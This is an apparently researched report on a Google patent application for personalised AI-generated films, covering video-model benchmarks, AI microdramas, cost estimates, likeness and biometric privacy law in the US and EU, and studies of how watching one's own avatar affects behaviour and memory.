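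Video quality seems to drop most at the first cut. *CAST-Bench* (2026), which covers sound as well as pictures, compares scores for videos of one to nine shots. Seedance fell from 78.0 to 70.0 and Kling 3.0 from 68.7 to 53.4, and both had their largest drop between one shot and two. After that, the scores varied without a steady decline. This is mildly encouraging for longer films, but nine shots are very few compared with a thousand.

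MSBench also doesn't test whether a character looks like a particular real person, which John's film would need. Its characters exist only as descriptions in a script, so Huang and colleagues could check whether a man looked the same in two shots but had no real face to compare him with. A system could do well on their test even if its John didn't look like him, as long as the character looked the same throughout.

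A character's condition and mood also have to carry over from one shot to the next. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 1,000 scenes that averaged 5.3 shots. Seedance again had the best overall score, 0.793 out of 1. It scored 0.928 for keeping objects in a consistent state but only 0.673 for the character's identity and 0.617 for a coherent emotional arc. Wang and colleagues found that even attractive videos often reset a character's physical state or changed the mood abruptly. In a crime caper, John might fall into a canal and be dry in the next shot, or suddenly stop grieving for his partner between shots.

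Seedance's overall score was slightly higher when it received a prompt for every shot (0.793) than when it received one prompt for the whole scene (0.766). This is another reason for Google's server to have a language model turn My Channel's one-paragraph prompt into a shot list first.

Several research groups have built software that does this and then supervises the video model. *Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a story into small units of action and then into clips. It draws a character sheet showing each person from several angles, and makes similar references for the main sets. For each clip, it uses these references to make a still image, which the video model then animates. It also records the story so far, so that later clips can take account of earlier ones.

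A reviewing program then checks the clip for problems such as a changed face or a vanished prop. If it finds one, it edits the instructions and the system makes the clip again, up to a set number of attempts. *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) describes a system with a similar loop. That system also has a separate memory for each character, which holds an approved picture and a voice sample. In its automatic mode, the system turns a short brief into a finished film without human review.

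My Channel would need an automatic mode like this, because Google couldn't pay someone to watch every viewer's film first. But software still can't judge videos reliably. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic judges agreed with human experts on which of two videos was better only 70 to 75 percent of the time. A reviewing program that was no more accurate would approve some bad takes and reject some good ones.

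The published tests also use videos much shorter than a feature film. MSBench's longest scripts are for 15-second videos, and the stories in *ViMax* (2026), a paper on another planning system, have 8 to 16 shots. Good results at that length make a watchable five-minute film plausible, but they are weak evidence that an audience would still follow the plot after an hour.

### AI-made series already on screens

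The largest audience for AI-made drama watches microdramas, which are series made for phones with episodes of a minute or two. The format suits the technology because each episode needs only a few shots, and viewers are less likely to notice small changes in a character's face on a small screen.

*AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that AI generated more than 90 percent of China's new microdramas in 2026, up from almost none the year before. It cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI series a day in the first half of the year, or roughly 290,000 in total. Oksana, a 26-year-old actor interviewed for the article, could once choose among short-drama jobs but now struggles to find any. She has nevertheless become "obsessed" with the AI series that replaced her and falls asleep listening to them.

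One of these series, *The Inverse Zone*, is a mystery about monsters made by only three people, all in their twenties or younger. Each of its first three episodes received more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents it as one of the latest hits. One hit is little evidence of how many people watch the other 290,000.

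The output can also look monotonous. *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem* (Lu, 2026) reports that Hongguo, ByteDance's microdrama platform, has told creators to stop giving characters in different series nearly identical faces. The Chinese article about Google's patent application refers to this platform in its headline, which calls My Channel an "AI Hongguo machine". A personal film would solve the problem for the lead, who would have John's face, but his love interest might still look like the ones in other viewers' films.

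Shortical, a company in Tel Aviv, sells AI microdramas by subscription. It started in January 2025 with live-action series, then switched to AI and grew to more than 110 people. *Shortical's AI-based short films could become a $100M business* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the company can make a film in as little as a day, has over a million viewers a month and may persuade as many as 20 percent of them to pay. It also reports that annual revenue could approach $100 million. With 200,000 paying viewers, each would have to pay about $500 a year, far more than most streaming services charge, so at least one of these figures may be optimistic.

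Shortical lets people offer their faces for future series through a page called "License Your Face". 林 (2026) explains in *Aki Avni授權AI分身演短劇，真人如何參與製作？* ("Aki Avni licensed an AI double for a short drama: how did the real person take part?") that applicants submit a link to a social media account and the company looks at the profile picture. If the company has a suitable role, it sends a contract that names the series, the part and the pay.

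Shortical does nearly the reverse of My Channel. It chooses a few faces and shows them to everyone, so it can divide the cost of a series among all its subscribers. Its best-known example is *Inevitable*, which premiered on 13 November 2026 and stars an AI double of the Israeli actor Aki Avni. *Shortical's AI-Generated 'Inevitable' Premieres With Approved AI Double From Aki Avni* (Patton, 2026) describes the series as fully AI-generated, but it had a human director and a human screenwriter, and 林 reports that Avni helped develop it. In the story, Avni gives his likeness to an AI film company and then finds that his double is connected to an attempted murder.

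Amazon's *Castle Walls* is closer to ordinary television. The Turkish studio Ay Yapım made the historical drama through its AI division, and Amazon released the two 15-minute episodes worldwide on Prime Video on 12 August 2026. According to GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore*, it was the first fully AI-generated long-form drama to premiere worldwide on a major streaming service.

"Fully" overstates AI's role. Two experienced screenwriters led the creative team, artists drew the characters and locations by hand, and voice actors recorded the dialogue in every language. The studio then generated the pictures with its own video model, trained only on its licensed catalogue. Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back*, writes more cautiously that AI did "much of the visual work". He also reports that Amazon bought an AI-generated film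 based on the studio's crime series *Çukur*, so Amazon must see some value in these productions, though GamesBeat gives no viewing figures for *Castle Walls*.

The only available cost estimate comes from the website of aivancity, a French AI school, which puts each episode at less than €200,000, compared with €500,000 to €1.5 million for a traditional one. The estimate may be unreliable, because the same article attributes the voices to voice cloning, which contradicts GamesBeat. If it is roughly right, a finished minute cost up to about €13,000. Most of that presumably went to paying people, since generating a minute of video costs only a few dollars.

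Amateurs can already make a microdrama for much less. *We Made an 'Off Campus' Microdrama for $150 Using AI* (Patton, 2026) describes how reporters at the entertainment news site TheWrap used a tool called StoReel to spoof a television series. The $150 presumably excludes the reporters' wages.

### What a film for John would cost

The video company PixVerse charges $4.80 for a minute of generated video, according to Generative AI Art's *Google's Vids Adds AI Avatars*, an issue of a newsletter on AI tools. At that price, the pictures for a 90-minute film would cost $432. The price includes PixVerse's profit, and Google could probably generate video more cheaply on its own chips.

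It also assumes that the model gets every shot right the first time. The makers of *Game Hunters*, an AI-produced Turkish animated series, generated 60,000 seconds of video, including tests and alternative versions, to get 3,900 seconds for the screen, according to the news agency Trend. At that ratio, about 15 to 1, John's film would cost about $6,600. An automatic system could accept more of its first attempts, but John would then see more mistakes.

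The income would be tiny by comparison. Television advertisers usually pay per thousand viewings. If they pay $30 per thousand and the film contains 12 half-minute advertisements, or four minutes an hour, each advertisement earns three cents when John sees it, and the whole film earns 36 cents. The price and the number of advertisements are assumptions, though reasonable ones for American streaming.

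So even with no retakes, the film would cost 1,200 times what it earned. It would still lose money under more favorable assumptions. Twice as many advertisements at twice the price would bring in $1.44, or 1/300 of the cost. If Google could also make the video for a tenth of PixVerse's price, it would spend $43.20 to earn that $1.44.

Barmack describes the proposal as selling advertisers access to an "audience of one". To cover $432, each of the 12 advertisers would have to pay $36 for half a minute of John's attention. A car dealer might pay that if John were about to buy a car, but a lemonade company would not.

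An ordinary film can recover its cost by attracting more viewers. If 1,200 people watched the same $432 film, the 36 cents earned from each would cover the cost, and further viewings would be nearly all profit. A personal film is made for one viewer, so each new viewer adds another $432 in costs. If a million people watched one film each, Google would spend $432 million and earn $360,000.

To break even on 36 cents, Google would need to generate video for 0.4 cents a minute. That would be a 1,200-fold drop from $4.80, so the price would have to halve about ten times, or about 14 times if the film needed as many retakes as *Game Hunters*. Google cut the price of its Omni model by 30 percent in November, and it would take 20 cuts of that size to reduce a price 1,200-fold. Prices for other kinds of AI have fallen that fast over several years, so this could happen, but not before Google has to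 answer the patent examiner in March.

If John paid $15 a month for a subscription and Google spent all of it on generating video, he would get just over three minutes a month.

### Shorter clips, shared scenes and swapped faces

Google could spend less by making less video for each person. The table compares several versions, using the same video price and the same three cents per advertisement.

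| What John watches | Video made only for him | Cost | Ad income | Cost divided by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal film with as many retakes as *Game Hunters* | 1,385 minutes | $6,646 | $0.36 | about 18,500 |
| A personal film, no retakes | 90 minutes | $432 | $0.36 | 1,200 |
| A one-minute clip with one advertisement | 1 minute | $4.80 | $0.03 | 160 |
| A shared film with nine personal minutes | 9 minutes | $43.20 | $0.36 | 120 |
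| A shared film with one personal scene | 90 seconds | $7.20 | $0.36 | 20 |
| A shared film with one personal shot | 4.5 seconds | $0.36 | $0.36 | 1 |

A short clip loses less money in total than the film and avoids most of the trouble with cuts. But it does better in the last column only because John watches half a minute of advertising for every minute of entertainment. At the film's rate of four minutes of advertising an hour, a clip would lose just as much money per minute watched.

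Shared scenes are more promising. Google could make one crime caper for 100,000 people and leave gaps for each viewer's own scenes. The 81 shared minutes in the table's fourth row would cost $389 to generate, or less than half a cent per viewer. Google could also afford human writers and editors for that part. But the personal scenes would have to fit the same plot for everyone, so John's love of baking contests might affect only a small detail, such as what he eats in one scene.

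At today's price, the advertising would pay for John to appear for 4.5 seconds. That seems too short to be useful in a thriller, but it is about right for one of the application's examples, in which a fan cheers in the stands at a cricket match. If the rest of the video is the same for every fan of Player 1, a few seconds of personal video would be enough, and Google could probably offer that long before it could offer anyone a leading role.

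Swapping John's face into an existing film would give him the lead without the cost of generating everything around him. *HunyuanCustom* included a way to replace a person in a video with someone from a photo. Decart's more recent model, Lucy 2.5, can change characters, clothes and settings in a live stream at 30 frames a second, and Generative AI Art reports that a change made in the first few seconds still holds minutes later. Software this fast could alter the film while John watched, so Google wouldn't have to make or store a separate copy.

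The newsletter gives no price for Lucy. To keep a 90-minute film within 36 cents, the swap could cost at most 24 cents an hour. The actual cost is probably higher, since renting a single powerful AI chip usually costs dollars an hour. But the gap is far smaller than 1,200-fold, and the software wouldn't need to run when the lead was off screen. John's voice would cost extra, though speech takes much less computing than video.

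A swap would also avoid most of the continuity problems, because people would already have written, filmed and edited the story. John's coat would stay wet after the canal because the actor's did. But John would not get the personal plot that the patent application promises, and the studio and the actor would have to agree to the change. Everyone else would get the same film with a different face in it, so viewers could still talk about it with each other.

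## The law on faces, voices and viewing records

David Greene, who presented programs on the US public radio network NPR for years, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026 because he believes it copied his voice. The lawsuit concerns NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast with AI hosts. *Greene v. Google* (Greene, 2026) accuses the company of "deliberate acts of theft". Google called the allegations baseless and said it had based the male host's voice on a paid professional actor it hired, according to PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*.

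The public evidence is thin so far. A forensic software company hired by Greene's lawyers compared the two voices and reported 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had trained NotebookLM on Greene's voice. Because the scale runs from −100 to 100, this is stronger support for Greene than the same figures would be on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is hardly conclusive. The finding also concerns the model's training data, while his case depends mostly on the voice it produces.

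Google moved Greene's case to federal court in March, arguing that his complaint was about copied recordings and so fell under federal copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 23 July in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that copyright can protect a recording but not a voice, and that Greene was objecting to a product that sounds like him.

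Google also filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not break any law. Coats (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that a California judge had overruled the demurrer. The case can continue, but no court has decided whether the voice is Greene's.

Greene relies mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. No general federal law establishes this right, so it varies by state. In California, according to the law firm Finnegan, Section 3344 of the Civil Code makes anyone who knowingly uses another person's voice, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent liable for damages. The minimum award is $750, and the injured person can also claim the profits from the use.

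California's courts also recognize an unwritten version of the right, which may matter more to Greene. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency had hired one of the singer Bette Midler's former backing vocalists to imitate her in a car commercial. A federal appeals court ruled that the statute didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was someone else's. But it let her sue under the unwritten right, which covers deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice.

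Google's use of a hired actor therefore answers part of Greene's case well, but the rest only partially. Google has the same problem as Ford if it wanted the actor to sound like Greene, but it should win if the actor just sounds like a radio host. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made much the same point to The Washington Post, saying Greene may lose if a jury hears only "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery".

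John's case would be simpler in one respect, because My Channel would copy his voice from his own recordings, so there would be no question whose voice it was. He isn't famous, but California's statute protects ordinary people too. Google would put his face and voice into a product and insert advertisements into it. That is very probably a commercial use, so the dispute would be about whether John had agreed.

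### Is an avatar biometric data?

Illinois has the strictest rules in the United States on how companies collect face and voice data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other things. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also delete the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company if that comes sooner.

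People can sue without showing harm. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person has counted as one violation. If Google negligently cloned the voices of 100,000 people in Illinois without a release, it could owe $100 million. Google agreed to pay that amount in 2022 to settle an Illinois lawsuit over face grouping in Google Photos.

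The act doesn't mention avatars, and it excludes ordinary photographs. But in 2017 a federal judge in the Google Photos dispute held that the act could cover a face template even if software made it from a photograph. An appeals court set a limit in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had converted the faces of people without accounts into strings of numbers while looking for its users in photos, and the court ruled for the company because, on the evidence, those numbers couldn't identify anyone.

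The numbers behind an avatar can often identify the person it depicts. In 2018, Google researchers built a voice-cloning system around a neural network that they had trained to tell speakers apart. The numbers that made a synthetic voice sound like John would also help a computer recognize him. A different design might avoid this, but a likeness good enough to convince John's family probably contains enough information to pick him out of a crowd. So Google would be unwise to rely on the *Zellmer* decision for its own viewers.

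Companies are still contesting what the law covers. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June to dismiss a suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users in violation of the Illinois act. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August Google and Meta each asked federal judges to dismiss other suits, in which book narrators and others allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI or other voice technology.

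The answer is less obvious under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as data that results from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics and can uniquely identify that person or confirm their identity. The numbers that describe an avatar may well fit this definition. However, the regulation's special restrictions apply only when a company processes such data *for the purpose* of identifying someone, and My Channel would use John's face to depict him.

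On that reading, the avatar itself is ordinary personal data, though Google would still need a legal basis to process it. The steps around the avatar could face stricter rules. To separate John's recordings from his family's, Google would have to identify him by comparing voices, which would require his explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. Google would also have to compare the voices of everyone else in the room, and they would have the same protection. The maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

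### Does a voice command permit a cloned voice?

When John asks his television for the next episode, he agrees to let Google process his words and play the episode. It's hard to see how he also agrees to let Google show a synthetic version of him proposing marriage in a romantic comedy. Under American tort law, consent generally covers the particular conduct a person agreed to, or substantially the same conduct, and cloning John's voice isn't substantially the same as processing his spoken request.

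Under some laws, a spoken command isn't enough because consent must be written. Illinois requires a written release, and New York's right of publicity statute requires written consent for commercial uses of a person's voice. A recent New York case involved a similar change of purpose. Two voice actors said that clients had hired them online to make recordings for research and for test scripts, and that the AI company Lovo then sold clones of their voices. The court let their claims under the New York statute proceed but dismissed several copyright claims, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025).

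California law is more favorable to Google because Section 3344 requires consent, but not in writing. Google could argue that John consented when he set up the television and accepted terms of service that mentioned personalized content. A court would probably want clearer consent for a cloned voice, but the argument isn't hopeless.

California's privacy law may also cause difficulties for Google. Duane Morris' *California Court Allows Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant* describes a woman who ordered a pizza by phone and alleges that an AI company, ConverseNow, intercepted and recorded the call without her knowledge. In August 2025 a federal judge let her claims go forward. John would have a weaker claim than hers because he knows he is talking to Google's assistant. A dinner guest who talks while John is holding the remote would have a stronger claim than John.

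Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A company that wants to use data for several purposes generally has to let people agree to each one separately. Google could try to avoid asking for consent by arguing that cloning is compatible with the original purpose of the recording. That depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, what people would reasonably expect, and the possible consequences for them. Few people expect recordings from their remote control to be used to cast them in a film.

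Google could solve most of this with a separate screen. There, it could tell John that it wants to use his past commands to create a synthetic voice for films that only he will see, and give him buttons to accept or refuse. In Illinois, he would have to accept before Google made the voiceprint. Google already gets this kind of permission for its avatars, so it would avoid a good deal of legal risk by using those recordings instead.

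### Viewing records

The main American law on viewing records is the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. In 1987 a reporter obtained a list of the videos rented by Robert Bork, a judge nominated to the Supreme Court, and wrote a newspaper article about his taste in films. The list was fairly dull, but members of Congress realized that their own rental records could be published too, and they passed the Act the following year.

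The act forbids a video provider from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable customer has watched without their consent. The consent must be in writing, on a form separate from the provider's other terms, and it can last up to two years. Customers can claim at least $2,500 in damages. Courts have applied the law to streaming, but they disagree about whether it protects people who watch free videos without an account.

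My Channel could mostly operate without such consent, because the act restricts disclosure far more than a company's own use. If Google takes John's YouTube history and puts his favorite titles in a prompt for its own video model, the record stays within the company. The act also requires a provider to destroy records within a year after they stop being necessary for their original purpose. But almost any record can be useful to a recommendation system, so this requirement does little to limit what goes into a prompt.

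Consent would matter if one company passed the information to another. If the system connected to other streaming services, as Monitor reported, Netflix would need John's consent to send Google a list of the thrillers he had watched. Google can safely choose a car commercial for a crime film if it does so internally, but it probably couldn't safely tell the carmaker that John, at a certain address, had watched that film.

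The film could also reveal John's viewing habits to anyone watching with him. In *Mollett v. Netflix* (2015), subscribers complained that Netflix showed their viewing history on their televisions, where family and guests could see it. The appeals court held that Netflix had disclosed the information to the subscribers themselves, even if other people were in the room. By the same reasoning, John would have no claim if his channel offered him a film that revealed his viewing habits while a guest was in the room.

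European law regulates how companies use viewing records as well as how they disclose them. Google needs a legal basis for building a profile from these records, and John can ask for a copy of his data or object to some kinds of profiling. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the same protection as a direct statement of it, and a year of viewing records could easily reveal that. The Digital Markets Act also requires Google to ask users before it combines their personal data from YouTube with data from services such as Maps and Search. A European version of My Channel might therefore have less data about John to use in its films.

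### Children who share the television

A household channel would almost certainly collect data about children. If its server detected a habit of watching children's films on Friday nights, as in the application's example, the operator would have trouble claiming that it did not know a child was present.

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to children under 13. If a service is aimed at them, or its operator knows that a user is under 13, the operator must get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information, which includes photographs and recordings of a child's voice. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, explicitly added face templates and voiceprints to the definition of personal information. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

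The rules have an exception for voice commands. If a child asks for a cartoon, the service can process the recording without a parent's consent as long as it uses the recording only to answer the request and deletes it immediately afterward. A system that stored the recording to use in videos later would lose the exception. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over accusations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long, among other failures.

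Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data without consent. Since then, YouTube has treated data from anyone watching a video marked as made for kids as a child's data, and it doesn't show personalized advertisements on those videos. If My Channel followed the same policy, it could hardly use the Friday films in the prompt.

American teenagers get much less protection, because the federal law covers only children under 13. In the EU, children can consent to online data processing at 16, though a country can set the age as low as 13. Online platforms there also can't use profiling to target advertisements at someone they are reasonably certain is a minor. Google could avoid many of these problems by limiting the avatar to adults, as it does in Gemini and YouTube, but it would still have to keep the children's voices out of John's.

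### People who never agreed

Player 1, the cricketer, has no account and so no consent screen where he could refuse, but the server could still legally use a good deal of information about him. In *C.B.C. v. Major League Baseball* (2007), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment allowed a fantasy baseball company to use players' names and statistics without a license. Adding Player 1's recent scores to a prompt should be equally safe legally.

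Showing him is riskier. Electronic Arts made a college football video game whose players closely matched real athletes, including their height, build and jersey numbers. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the company's free speech defense because the game realistically depicted the athletes doing what had made them famous. An AI-generated Player 1 scoring a century in a packed stadium would be a similar depiction.

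California's statute has an exception for sports broadcasts and accounts, which Google might cite, but this video would show strokes that Player 1 never played, so it is hard to call it an account. If he lived in India, he could also sue there. In 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered several defendants to stop offering AI tools that imitated the singer Arijit Singh's voice.

A generic batsman would be the cheapest solution, and the fan might prefer one to no film at all. Otherwise, Google could license players' likenesses, as OpenAI arranged to license Disney's characters. A license might allow Player 1 to appear in the stadium but not in the fan's kitchen.

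John's relatives have less bargaining power. Suppose he gives the system a wedding photo and it casts his sister as a jewel thief. Google would earn advertising money from her likeness as it would from Player 1's, though she isn't selling hers to anyone and he isn't selling his to John. Google's rule that Gemini users must get permission before using other people's faces would help establish what John did wrong. But the Illinois act requires a release from his sister or someone legally authorized to act for her, and being her brother doesn't give John that authority.

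The *Zellmer* decision suggests that Google could handle the photo by finding John's face, discarding the others and keeping no numbers that could identify them. Casting his sister, however, would require a detailed and lasting record of her face. In Europe, the GDPR doesn't apply to John's purely personal use of a family photo, but that exemption wouldn't cover Google, which would be processing the photo as a business.

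### The NO FAKES bill and European labels

A federal right could replace some of this variation between states. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right to control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas, and would make companies and individuals liable for producing or distributing unauthorized replicas (Donaldson 2026, for the law firm Holland & Knight). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026.

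The bill then stalled. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was worried about free speech, including satire and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

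Even if the bill passed, its effect on My Channel would depend on how it treats private copies. The version its sponsors introduced in 2025 mainly covered replicas made available to the public. A film streamed to one living room might fall outside that, which would leave Player 1 with no more protection than he has now. Liability for producing a replica, as in Donaldson's summary, would help him much more.

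The EU's AI Act requires labels rather than permission. Companies that offer generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on its output, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, but it didn't postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes. A new service such as My Channel would get no extra time.

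Google's SynthID watermark is the kind of mark the first duty requires. The second duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so John doesn't have to label a clip he makes of himself with a Gemini avatar. If Google's server makes the clip automatically and streams it to him, Google is arguably the one using the AI and would have to label the clip.

The law defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. John's crime caper might not qualify, since he knows he has never robbed a bank, but the invented cricket innings easily could. For obviously fictional works, the law requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the viewing, so a line in the opening titles might be enough. These rules don't let Player 1 block a properly labeled film of himself.

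### Are the existing consent rules enough?

There is a decent argument that existing laws are enough. Illinois and the EU already require clear permission for many of the things My Channel would do with a viewer's body, and the penalties are large enough to matter to a company of Google's size. Courts have also adapted old rules to new technology without much trouble. Google argued that Greene's case was unlike Midler's because no human did the imitating, and Breyer answered that the earlier decision was about imitation in general. Courts would need years to interpret a new law, and it might, as Cruz fears, restrict satire that existing laws allow.

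The argument is weaker for viewers in some states. Texas also requires consent for voiceprints and face scans, but only its attorney general can sue. Many states have no comparable law, so viewers there would depend on the right of publicity, general consumer law and Google's promises.

Even strict rules are hard to enforce. Greene found out about NotebookLM because journalists and users told him. Player 1 and King's estate would be unlikely to learn of films shown only in private homes, and a fan who had enjoyed a chat with his hero would be unlikely to report it. A right to sue would do little for outsiders like Player 1 unless Google had to check permissions before its server made the film.

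Viewers can refuse, but it is unclear what they would be agreeing to. Since 2025, some contracts for digital replicas of performers have been unenforceable in California if they don't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them. Shortical's contracts name the series and the part, and the company pays. John would get a switch marked "on", and his face could be in a new story every week. Existing law would probably treat turning it on as consent if the screen beside the switch were clear enough, and in most of the United States Google would not have to show him the plot first.

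## What watching yourself does to viewers, and whether they want it

In experiments, seeing an avatar of themselves has led people to exercise more, prefer unfamiliar brands and occasionally remember doing things they never did. Most of these experiments lasted only minutes and used short clips or virtual reality scenes without a plot. No published study seems to have examined people who watched hours of fiction starring themselves, so predictions about how John would react to My Channel rely on fairly indirect evidence.

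### Does seeing yourself change what you do?

Much of the early research comes from Stanford University's Virtual Human Interaction Lab, which Jeremy Bailenson directs. *Virtual Self-Modeling* (Fox and Bailenson, 2009) describes three experiments in which students wore a headset and saw an avatar, usually with their own face on a generic body.

In the first, 63 students did arm exercises with light weights and could then continue or leave. Some saw their avatar grow thinner as they exercised and fatter as they stood still. They did 16 extra repetitions on average, compared with 1.7 for students whose avatar never changed and 0.6 for students who saw an empty room. Seeing themselves therefore had almost no effect unless the avatar responded to what they did, and an ordinary film can't respond to its viewer.

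In the second experiment, 53 students marched in place in front of an avatar that gained or lost weight. Those who saw their own face did 62 voluntary repetitions on average, and those who saw a stranger's face did 28. But the number of repetitions varied widely among students, and which face they saw accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation.

The third experiment was closer to television because the 73 students only watched. For five minutes and 20 seconds, each saw their own avatar running on a treadmill, their own avatar standing around, or a stranger's avatar running. A day later, the students who had seen themselves run reported an average of 142 minutes of exercise since the experiment. The other two groups reported 62 and 67 minutes.

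An extra 75 minutes of exercise is a surprisingly large effect for five minutes of watching. None of the students guessed the purpose of the experiment, so they probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. But they reported their own exercise, and Fox and Bailenson call the results preliminary and note that the students were an active group in a health-conscious part of the country. The students also rated their avatars' resemblance to them at only about 2.7 out of 5, so the effect, whatever its cause, didn't require a good likeness.

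People don't always copy their avatars. Fox, Bailenson and Binney (2009) showed people a virtual model eating, then watched whether they ate candy themselves. Men who felt strongly that they were in the virtual world were more likely to eat the candy than men who didn't, while women who felt the same way were less likely to eat it. A film in which John enjoys a sponsor's chocolate might make some viewers want it and others avoid it.

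Researchers have since replaced the headset with AI video. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested clips that used face-swapping software to put people's faces on fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). In a one-week trial with 28 participants, one group watched one of these 30-to-40-second clips before each exercise. By the end of the week, their crunch totals had risen by about 62 percentage points more than those of a control group that saw no clips. The difference for wall-sits wasn't statistically reliable.

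Another group heard encouragement in an AI clone of their own voice and did no better than the control group. Many of them found the recordings funny or distracting. This is a small concern for My Channel, because a thriller would be less effective if John found his character's voice funny.

He and colleagues then ran a four-week trial with 31 people, this time without the voice recordings. The people who watched themselves still outperformed the control group, but they improved more slowly after two weeks and said in interviews that they had gotten used to the clips. Only 15 of the 31 were still taking part at the end. The video group dropped out at about the same rate as the control group, so seeing themselves every day didn't noticeably help keep people in the trial.

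The trial had so few participants that it could have detected only a large difference in dropout. The video group also had just four clips to watch, whereas My Channel would keep making new ones. And because the control group didn't watch a stranger do the exercises, the trial can't separate the effect of viewers seeing their own faces from the effect of watching a fit person.

The face may matter less than the personal story. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk with a chatbot for seven minutes. Most talked to an AI version of their older self, which the researchers built from details of each person's life and presented as text, a voice or an avatar with an aged face. All three forms strengthened people's sense of connection to their future self more than a neutral chatbot did, with no significant differences between them. The avatar made the future seem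 slightly more vivid.

A conversation is different from a film, so this result is only suggestive. If it carries over to film, a story about a man from Leeds with John's job and sister might affect John nearly as much with an actor's face as with his own. Using an actor's face would also avoid much of the legal trouble over using John's.

### Remembering things that never happened

In *Doppelgangers*, an overview of his lab's work, Bailenson (2012) describes an experiment by Kathryn Segovia on whether avatars can give children false memories. Some of the children watched themselves swim with whales in virtual reality. Bailenson writes that more than half of the elementary school children who saw this later believed they had really done it. Many added details of their own, such as what they had eaten beforehand.

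The full results are less dramatic. Segovia assigned 55 preschool and elementary school children to four groups, in which they watched their own avatar, watched another child's avatar, imagined the event, or did nothing in particular. Among the elementary school children, those who watched themselves formed more false memories than those who did nothing, but so did those who only imagined the event. The preschoolers' results didn't differ between groups.

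The effect may also have faded. After a correction for uneven variation between the groups, the difference between watching yourself and doing nothing was significant immediately afterward (p = 0.03) but only borderline about five days later (p = 0.06). The 55 children were divided by age and group into sets of about seven, so one or two children could change the percentages a lot. The experiment is still a good reason to keep children's likenesses out of My Channel, as Google does with its current avatars.

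The best-known experiment on adults and AI images appears in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The team was led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and included Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who pioneered research on false memories. They showed 200 American adults 24 pictures, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes and then showed them a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same pictures, versions that AI had partly altered, or five-second AI videos made from either kind. The alterations included a different expression on a woman's face and an added military vehicle.

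The researchers then asked what had been in the original pictures. The table shows the average number of false memories for the 12 pictures they altered for some groups.

| Second set | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original pictures | 2.3 |
| AI videos of the original pictures | 2.8 |
| AI-altered pictures | 3.8 |
| AI videos of the altered pictures | 4.6 |

People who watched videos of altered pictures had about twice as many false memories as the control group. They were also more confident in those memories, rating their confidence 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5. Making a video from an unaltered picture had little effect, so the changed details caused most of the increase.

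The researchers had labeled the second set "AI-enhanced", but people still formed false memories. The label didn't identify which details were new, and Google's watermarks don't either. If the cricket fan saw the real highlights one day and an invented version the next, he could easily confuse the two a couple of days later.

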